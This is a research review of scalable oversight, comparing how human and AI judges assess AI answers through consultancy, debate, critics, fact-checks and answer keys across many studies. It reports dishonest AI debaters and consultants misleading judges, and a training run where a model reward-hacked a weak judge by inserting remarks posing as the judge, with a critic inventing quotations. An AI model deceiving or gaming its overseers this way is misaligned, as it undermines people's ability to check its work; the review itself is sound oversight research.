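Participants in the preliminary experiment could consult only the model, but the 106 freelancers in the main experiment of *Confirmation bias* could search the web. Each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. For each question, they gave an estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613), and then spent about 20 minutes researching it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. One group also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

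The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. A separate group of ten people, who did the same work without seeing any AI answers, averaged 73%. The AI's answers were right three times in four. People who saw them and spent 20 minutes checking did about as well as people who never saw them, and no better than if they had accepted every answer.

People became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

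This reasoning is sound only for someone who would have found the contrary evidence if it existed. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a researcher who looks into a wrong answer finds the error with probability h. If the search turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − h))

For an expert with an h of 0.8, this is 94%, a real gain in confidence. For a novice with an h of 0.1, it is 77%, so an unsuccessful search should hardly change the novice's mind. But novices have little idea what their own h is. Someone who doesn't know evidence law also doesn't know how hard it is to find the exception that settles the case.

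The researchers call the effect confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. That reading is reasonable, but they didn't randomly assign a group to do its research before seeing the AI's answer, so they couldn't separate the bias from ordinary difficulty with the subject. Of the ten people without AI answers, two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others, while two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong at it, but ten people are too few to establish that.

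The AI-written research questions probably failed because most of them were unhelpful. Specialists reviewed the lists for the answers GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among the questions the model had marked as high priority, the share was only 55%. Participants lacked the knowledge needed to pick out the useful questions.

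Both experiments tested simple forms of assistance and did not include debates of several rounds. Recchia's team warns against drawing conclusions from them about scalable oversight in general. Recchia also co-authored a paper on multi-round debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

### Two advisers instead of one

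In a debate, an opponent who knows where to look is responsible for finding contrary evidence. Michael and colleagues tested debate with people in place of AI systems, because they wanted debaters as skilled as future models might be. Most of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a story from QuALITY, and the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judges lacked a baseline for the answers. In 91% of debates, they began by giving each of the two options a chance of between 45% and 55%.

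Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. A consultant who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The most common problem in failed debates, present in 46% of them, was that the honest debater had used the evidence poorly. Michael and colleagues find this hopeful because better debaters should make fewer such mistakes, whereas a better dishonest consultant would hide evidence more effectively.

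Their results with GPT-4 as the adviser fit this account but don't confirm it. Judges did about equally well in AI debates (78% correct) and AI consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right more often when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), apparently because they noticed its clumsy lies but stayed somewhat suspicious even when it was honest. The comparison between human debate and consultancy has its own weakness, because the team added consultancy partway through the project and the mix of debaters changed over time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Michael also cautioned that the result came from only one domain.

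Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got AI debaters to perform better on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. Human judges, who made 953 decisions in the final phase, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no adviser. In debates where the judges only read the transcript, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. This could help an overseer who can refer doubtful cases to someone else.

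Letting the judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. One possible reason is that judges who haven't read the story don't know which question would settle the matter, while the opposing debater does.

In further tests by Khan and colleagues with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. But debate still rewards a model for persuading the judge, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that this is not always the same as helping the judge understand.

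These results depended on verified quotations. Without them, Khan and colleagues say, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and a judge who had never seen the original could not find out. The debaters compete to quote the relevant parts of the story, which gives the judge a small part of the missing baseline. In Michael's experiment, judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average. For a shop owner with an AI-written program, the closest equivalent might be a test that anyone can run and whose result nobody can dispute, which a debate about whether the code is "well designed" would not provide.

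### Non-programmers judging code

The judges in these debates could have answered the questions themselves if they had been given the story. The shop owner is worse off, because seeing the code doesn't help. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilot studies in which a group at New York University tried to reproduce this larger gap. Five people with no programming experience were shown a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They had a search engine and either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. Each pilot consisted of ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used GPT-4 Turbo on fairly easy code, and the second used Claude 3 Opus on harder code.

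| Experiment | Who argued | Right with debate | Right with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| First New York University pilot | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second New York University pilot | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The numbers in the pilots are far too small to rank one adviser against two. Non-programmers appeared to judge code very well, and to do better with a single adviser, but the group drew neither conclusion. The pilots were meant to simulate an AI that could exploit people's ignorance, and the consultants that defended wrong answers fooled almost nobody. The author therefore considered the setting invalid and did not count the result against debate.

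The judges' explanations show how they managed. One function counted the sentences in a text that began with the word "I", and the judge had to say whether the count for "Hello world" was 0 or 1. The consultant defending 1 fell back on words like "metaphorically" and "abstract", and the judge concluded that it had no evidence. Another consultant claimed that 14 was less than 5. One judge solved the problem directly by working through a calculation by hand. The judges had no baseline for normal code, but the models' lies were bad enough that they could detect them from what they knew about arithmetic and evasive answers.

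The marketing and sales staff whom Virk and Liu studied were much less successful at judging an AI's data analyses. They had to find flaws that nobody had pointed out, in work that the AI had not deliberately falsified. The pilot judges knew that exactly one of two answers was correct, and they could watch an adviser struggle to defend the wrong one.

The pilots failed for reasons that would have applied to many similar experiments at the time. Companies had trained the available models to be honest, and Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On easy questions, it sometimes switched sides and argued for the truth. On harder questions, the wrong answers were easier to defend, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes. The judges rarely used the search engine, and some who did searched for a variable name, not realizing that the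 programmer had made it up.

The group would train models to deceive persuasively and then test debate against them. That makes sense if the danger is an AI that misleads people well, but it could bias the comparison in debate's favor. If researchers keep only the settings in which a lone adviser fools people, they will always be comparing debate with a method they selected for its weakness.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

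All these debate experiments used judges with no particular opinion about the answer. Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they didn't test whether debate works on people with strong views. A judge with a wrong baseline needs more than information. Suppose a debate supplies evidence that favours the true answer by nine to one. A judge who began at 50% should end at 90% and decide correctly, but one who gave the truth a 5% chance should end at about 32% and decide wrongly, even after weighing the evidence perfectly. Someone who also distrusts unwelcome evidence will move less.

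*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (NeurIPS 2025) describes an experiment with such judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some had two AI advisers arguing opposite sides, and others had a single adviser. The researchers concluded that debate helps. However, their judges could draw on years of public argument about both subjects, unlike someone meeting an unknown story for the first time.

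An overseer can also acquire a strong belief from the AI itself. The participants who researched GPT-4's answers had little opinion on evidence law before reading them, but were no longer neutral afterwards. Recchia's team suspects that the same could happen even if judges aren't shown an answer, because people who consider a model highly competent may guess which side its answer would support and lean that way before the debate begins. The team suggests that future tests of debate should deliberately show judges the model's answer first, to see whether debate still works despite the bias.

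### Comparing oversight with simple acceptance

People overseeing a deployed model usually have to decide whether to accept one answer from one AI. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this exchange has the structure of consultancy. But in the experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 50%. A deployed model chooses its own answer, so a person who always agrees with it is right as often as the model is.

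This greatly affects how impressive debate looks. An accuracy of 88% is far above 50%, but below what people would get by accepting the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time. In a comparable test by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. A person who adopted that model's answers would probably have beaten the human debate judges. Recchia's team knew of no published test in which people judging a leading model did better with any oversight method than with "open consultancy", where the model argues for the answer it chooses.

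The hit rate matters as well as average accuracy, because someone who accepts every answer catches none of the wrong ones. Debate may still be worthwhile if it helps people catch some of the model's wrong answers, even if they make a few more mistakes elsewhere. People did better when shown both arguments in cases where GPT-3.5 was wrong, which is modest evidence that debate could help in this way. Settling the question would require experiments that report hit rates and false alarm rates for models that choose their own answers.

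The format of the questions also limits what these experiments can show. In the debate experiments, as in those by Recchia's team, judges chose between two options and knew that one was correct, so any good argument against one option counted in favour of the other. The shop owner can't reason this way, because the program might contain no serious flaws or a dozen, and an AI debater that refuted one worry would leave the others unresolved. The judges also mostly lacked decisive evidence rather than the ability to use it, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate research as often focusing on judges who lack such evidence.

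## Experiments with AI judges that know less than the model they judge

Experiments with human judges stay small because people's time is expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge instead. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 to save money and work faster, and their study made about five million model calls. An AI judge also gives the experimenter more control, because the same model can judge a debate both with and without the article being debated. A person who has read the article can't then judge the debate without knowing what it says.

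In some settings, the AI judge is the overseer rather than a stand-in for a person. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts determine which answers another model learns to repeat. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the other model may learn to produce more answers of that kind.

### What AI judges leave out

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people and models on debates about little-known science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, though some of that may be chance, since switching answers at random would also move a score of 41% towards 50%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which could be chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. One AI judge's result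 is therefore a poor guide to how people or other models will do.

One reason, suggested by the starting scores, is that the larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they were not really judging an unfamiliar subject. Carro and colleagues also tried instructing models to hold a false belief about the topic. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 got 13% of questions right before the debate and 8% after. But the model was instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons, so the result may show how it handled conflicting instructions rather than how a mistaken overseer reasons.

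Kenton and colleagues also suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

### A missing text and a missing skill

The 2024 experiments used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. On questions about an article they could not see, all the judges except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with consultancy or unaided. Judges did even better when they could read the article, so debate only partly made up for the missing baseline.

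The results were mixed on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where both sides had the same information. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself. A plausible explanation is that a quotation can supply part of a missing text but not the skill to follow a mathematical argument.

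Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its own answer, as a deployed model does. With a single adviser, judges tended to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. The judges may have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only more suspicious.

### Adding a critic

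*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes experiments that help to settle this, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives the full results. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a problem and defends its answer. A critic, a second copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it considers wrong, and the judge can see the whole problem. For comparison, the judge also gives verdicts without the critic's response.

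The problems were 976 programming tasks, which could be marked with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. It is the average of two scores:

F1 for right answers = 2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + all mistaken verdicts)

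F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + all mistaken verdicts)

The table shows this calculation for Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 120 puzzles, with counts derived from the published error rates. The first column is for a hypothetical judge that accepts everything.

| | Accepts everything | Proposer only | Proposer and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
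| Right answers accepted (of 75) | 75 | 74 | 75 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 45) | 0 | 23 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 63% | 81% | 92% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The critic raised macro-F1 by 14 points here, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. Two other pairs of models gained about as much, and for two more, Elasky and colleagues could not distinguish any gain from chance. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

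| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, proposer only | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
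| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The published error rates also show roughly how often each judge rejected wrong answers. With a critic, that share rose from 51% to 78% for the Gemini judge, from 30% to 53% for the Opus judge and from 39% to 67% for the larger Qwen judge. These three judges still rejected fewer than 5% of correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just rejecting more answers of both kinds. The gpt-oss judge rejected about 58% of wrong answers with or without a critic.

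Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that improved, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On code, Elasky and colleagues also tried a second proposer that defended its own answer, to test whether the judge just needed more material. This made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

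Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three successful pairs but not in the other two. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of relying on the critic's word.

Calculated from the error rates, the critic's macro-F1 was roughly 12 to 20 points higher than the unaided judge's in the successful pairs, less than one point higher in the smaller Qwen pair, and lower in the gpt-oss pair. Every critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for a pair to succeed.

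The programming task "Construct a tree" shows a judge making good use of an objection. A program receives two numbers, n and s. It must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The root's subtree always has size n, and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least 1, so the smallest possible total is

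n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

A star, in which every other node is attached directly to the root, reaches this minimum. But the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. With three nodes, the minimum is 5, so the program accepted two impossible totals, 3 and 4.

Without the critic, the judge retraced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, ticked them off in a table and approved the program. None of those inputs could have exposed the error. After the critic pointed out the minimum for a star, the judge worked it out for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, which neither debater had tested. The program answered "Yes" and built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program. The critic had supplied a small piece of the missing baseline, which the judge could confirm with simple arithmetic.

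The gpt-oss judge received an equally useful objection but failed to use it. In a task called "Blocked Points", the program set m to 1, doubled it while it was smaller than n, and printed 4 × m. When n is 0, the doubling never starts, so the program prints 4 instead of the correct answer, 1. The critic identified n = 0 as the failing case but wrongly gave the program's output as 0. In a table, the judge wrongly described the code as having a special rule that printed 1 for n = 0. It approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

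If the judge had traced the program for n = 0, it would have seen that the critic's objection was correct even though the critic gave the wrong output. The judge had the code and needed no subject knowledge beyond what the critic had given it.

The explanation is plausible but rests on five pairs. In each pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so we can't tell from the results whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models. The figures for checking come from another model, Claude Opus, which classified the transcripts, and no human checked how reliable it was. Still, a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss easily.

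### Stronger judges and an audit before use

Elasky and colleagues then gave the same programming debates to a stronger judge, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model. The critic's contribution shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because macro-F1 without the critic rose from 0.692 to 0.805 while macro-F1 with the critic barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. This fits the idea that a critic helps by providing information the judge lacks.

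Part of the critic's original 14-point contribution came from the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and demand a worked test. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge did better without a critic than it had before, and the critic's contribution fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this as the more reliable figure. In one case under the original instructions, the judge overruled both debaters and rejected a correct program. It claimed that a line would corrupt a list, although the line above prevented that.

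Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also found that the judge's ability matters. They gave models chess-style Elo ratings for judging and for debating. On a test of truthfulness, the judging rating rose with a model's general ability, while the debating rating stayed flat. The judging rating may have risen partly because stronger judges knew more of the answers. From these ratings, they estimated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseen model is 400 points stronger in general ability, even with a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next.

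Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before using debate to label answers. The critic and the unaided judge each classify a small sample of cases from the intended use whose correct answers are known, which shows whether the critic has an advantage. The auditor then runs short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge checks objections or only paraphrases them. If either test fails, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help.

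An overseer without a baseline can do only part of this audit alone. Comparing the critic with the judge requires an answer key for the sample, and a very small sample may not be informative. Even with 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for the Gemini judge's gain ran from 6 to 23 points. Reading the transcripts is easier. Anyone who can follow a short program could have seen that the judge in "Blocked Points" had invented a rule.

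### Training a model against a weak judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm when a model trains on the judge's verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit those mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a fixed, weaker judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic.

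When the team trained a critic alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who lack correct answers can't see when a model starts getting worse, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

Although the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, training rewarded it for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Against a judge limited to fewer than fifty words and no private reasoning, it invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer reply made this judge more reliable, whereas later speeches had added almost nothing in the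 experiments without training. A judge that accepts objections on the critic's word would be especially easy to exploit in these conditions.

### Fact checks that made a judge worse

In another experiment from 2026, the judge knew nothing about the subject. The experimenter had a model invent three continents, write a page about the politics and history of each, and produce 106 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the page and argued for opposite answers. The judge, either another copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate.

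The judge could also submit a limited number of statements to a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model that could read the page. The fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes" if the page supported the statement, "no" if the page contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge | Debates per judge |
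|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0% | not tested | 39 |

The 70B judge succeeded without any checks partly because the dishonest debater could tell only mild lies. In a debate about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy, the dishonest debater accepted that iron output had overtaken the old bronze output and merely called this "misleading". A debater that invented production figures might have done much better against a judge that couldn't look them up.

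The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without fact-checks but wrong with them, and found two causes. About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began when the fact-checker called a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The page recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the honest debater lost credit even though the payment had happened.

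In about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors, the fact-checker answered correctly. The judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and took the fact-checker's "yes" as a sign that the whole argument was sound.

The false "no" answers came mainly from a flaw in the fact-checking model, which broke its instructions. The judge contributed by putting two claims into one question when it could have asked about the payment alone. With one check, the 70B judge lost 28 debates instead of 6, so between 22 and 28 of the losses were new. If the fact-checker caused 60% of those, accurate answers might have left roughly 11 to 15 losses, or about 3.5% to 5%. That is still more than 6, but a difference of five to nine debates about three invented worlds is weak evidence of harm.

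Accurate information can't make a judge that reasons perfectly less accurate on average, because the judge can always ignore it. The danger is that a judge will give a fact check too much weight. Suppose that statements by honest debaters pass a check 90% of the time and statements by dishonest ones pass 80% of the time, since liars also use true facts. A judge who is 98% sure that one debater is lying should still be 97.8% sure after that debater's statement passes. If a statement by the other debater fails, the judge should still be about 96% sure, so neither result should change the verdict.

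The experiment plausibly shows that a few facts can mislead an overseer who can't tell which facts matter or how reliable they are. In the invented worlds, a judge that knew nothing about the subject had to choose what to check, and the answers were sometimes false. The experiment doesn't establish that a little reference knowledge is worse than none, since human judges in the earlier debates about stories did well with a few verified quotations chosen by debaters who had read the story.

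The result with twenty checks doesn't show that more knowledge solves the problem, either. Even if twenty checks were no better than five, the judge would have about a one-in-eight chance of getting all 39 debates right.

A better test would give judges the same debates with fact checks that a person had verified. If the dishonest side still won more often than with no checks, the fact-checker's errors could not explain the result. A second group of judges could receive one accurate fact chosen by someone who had read the page. If those judges improved while judges who chose their own checks got worse, the harm would come from judges choosing the wrong facts to check. The test would also need debaters that invent facts, since a judge that already gets 98% of debates right has almost no room to improve.

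## Grading answers with and without an answer key

The fact checks in that experiment gave judges only some of the knowledge they lacked. An answer key has a reference answer to every question, so a grader who has one only needs to compare each answer with the reference. Researchers can measure how much this baseline helps by having a judge grade the same answers with and without the key.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, did this mainly with questions about business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test, and had six models answer all 200. Human graders marked the 1,200 responses as right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders had no clear verdict.

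In one question, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. Accounting rules allow a simplified treatment of such small leases, which spreads the cost evenly, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is

(3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) / 2 × 9/12 = $7,875

A judge with the key can look for 7,875, but one who has no key and doesn't know the rule might well accept $3,000, the amount the business actually paid that year.

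Five of the six models also served as judges. They graded with no key, with a key they had written themselves, and with a human-written key. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the human graders and three of these judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No key | Own key | Human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
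| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human answer key, the judges were of little use on questions they couldn't answer. An overall average hides this because GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so most of the responses it graded were to questions it could answer. The average will become more misleading as models improve. Suppose a judge grades 90% of responses correctly on questions it can answer and 60% on the rest. If it can answer 70% of the questions, its overall accuracy is 81%. If it can answer 95%, its overall accuracy rises to 88.5%, even though it is no better at grading the questions it can't answer, which are where people most need help.

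A self-written key adds little because it repeats the judge's mistakes. If GPT-4o calculates the lease expense as $3,000, its key will contain that figure, and it will mark the correct answer of $7,875 wrong. In a second task, the judges had to pick the correct response from a pair. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, writing its own key first lowered its agreement with the human graders from 0.30 to 0.16.

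A good key also made up for a weaker judge. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human graders more when it had their key than GPT-4o did without one. The table covers different questions for each judge, but Krumdick and colleagues report that a small model with a key could also beat a larger one without it on the same responses. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that models with a reference answer could grade accurately even on questions they had answered wrongly.

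The human graders of the finance questions also had the human-written key, which probably accounts for some of the agreement.

### The same test on a current model

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, avoided this problem by computing their answer key from a database of 45,441 experimental records on perovskite solar cells. The key covered 755 questions, such as what the median efficiency of a group of cells was or how many papers met a condition. Six question-answering systems, all built on the same small model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

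Three judges graded these answers with the key, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with neither. The retrieved material was up to eight passages from papers and, for one system, its database queries and their results.

| Judge | Given | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 91.1% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
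| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 88.9% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 89.7% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 69.9% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 54.3% | 41.1% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 83.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 74.4% | 44.5% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 42.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable than GPT-4o, but it also lost much of its reliability without an answer key. Qwen3-14B, which can run on a single consumer graphics card, caught about as many wrong answers with the key as Opus did without it, and rejected about half as many right ones. Opus's d′, which measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.7 without the key, compared with 2.2 and 2.4 for the two small models with it.

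Without the key, Opus agreed with the true verdict on 84.9% of answers. This agreement rate makes the loss from removing the key look smaller than it was, because four in five answers were wrong and a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed on 79.6%.

The judge's errors can also cancel out. With the retrieved material, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers correct, almost exactly the true share. But it had rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted about 9% of the wrong ones, and these errors nearly balanced because wrong answers were much more common. Someone who checked only the total would have concluded that the judge was very accurate.

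The smaller judges even ranked the six systems incorrectly. Without the answer key, both gave first place to a system that looked nothing up and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of that system's wrong answers.

### Why the retrieved passages helped so little

Eight passages can't establish a median that depends on hundreds of papers, so even a judge who reads them carefully doesn't know the answer. In other experiments, source material helped a great deal when it contained what the judge needed.

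*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. The reply sounds careful, and declining to guess is often sensible. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

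Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on one collection of claims about source texts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but price affected accuracy far less than access to the source did.

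The judges didn't need the whole source either. In tests on a collection with human-marked errors, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the text still found 98% of the errors it found with all of it. This is encouraging for an overseer checking whether a summary or reply is faithful to a document, but it doesn't help one who needs to know whether the document itself is complete or true.

### Generous judges and strict ones

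Many models give high scores by default when they grade without an answer key. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. The judges' scores clustered near the top of the scale and varied from one run to the next. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong when a judge sees each one in isolation.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same tendency in three languages. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the judges' verdicts in some settings, though the typical effect was smaller. A comparison with a sample of human verdicts showed that the changes were generally for the better.

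Opus rejected nearly a third of the correct solar-cell answers, apparently because it could not confirm the statistics. A judge's default toward accepting or rejecting can also vary with the kind of answer. Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from querying the database, compared with 6% to 11% of those from systems that relied on retrieved text. The database answers were also right more often, so perhaps the wrong ones looked too much like the right ones.

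A model judge's reliability also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had models assess safety without reference answers. The judges were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overtly harmful content such as violence, probably because a violent threat is recognizable from its wording, while bad investment advice can be worded exactly like good advice.

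### Wrong and incomplete keys

The answer key itself needs checking. MT-Bench supplies reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 they planned to use and found that 15 either were wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning. They corrected all 15 before running their experiment.

The researchers also altered good keys to see how a bad key affects grading. The figures below are the five judges' average agreement with the human graders on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

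| Key given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written and correct | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
| Belonging to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

An irrelevant key did no harm, presumably because the judges could see it was irrelevant. Judges with a slightly wrong key did much worse than judges with none, because the key led them to reject correct answers. They were again confident in a wrong baseline, but here someone else had supplied it.

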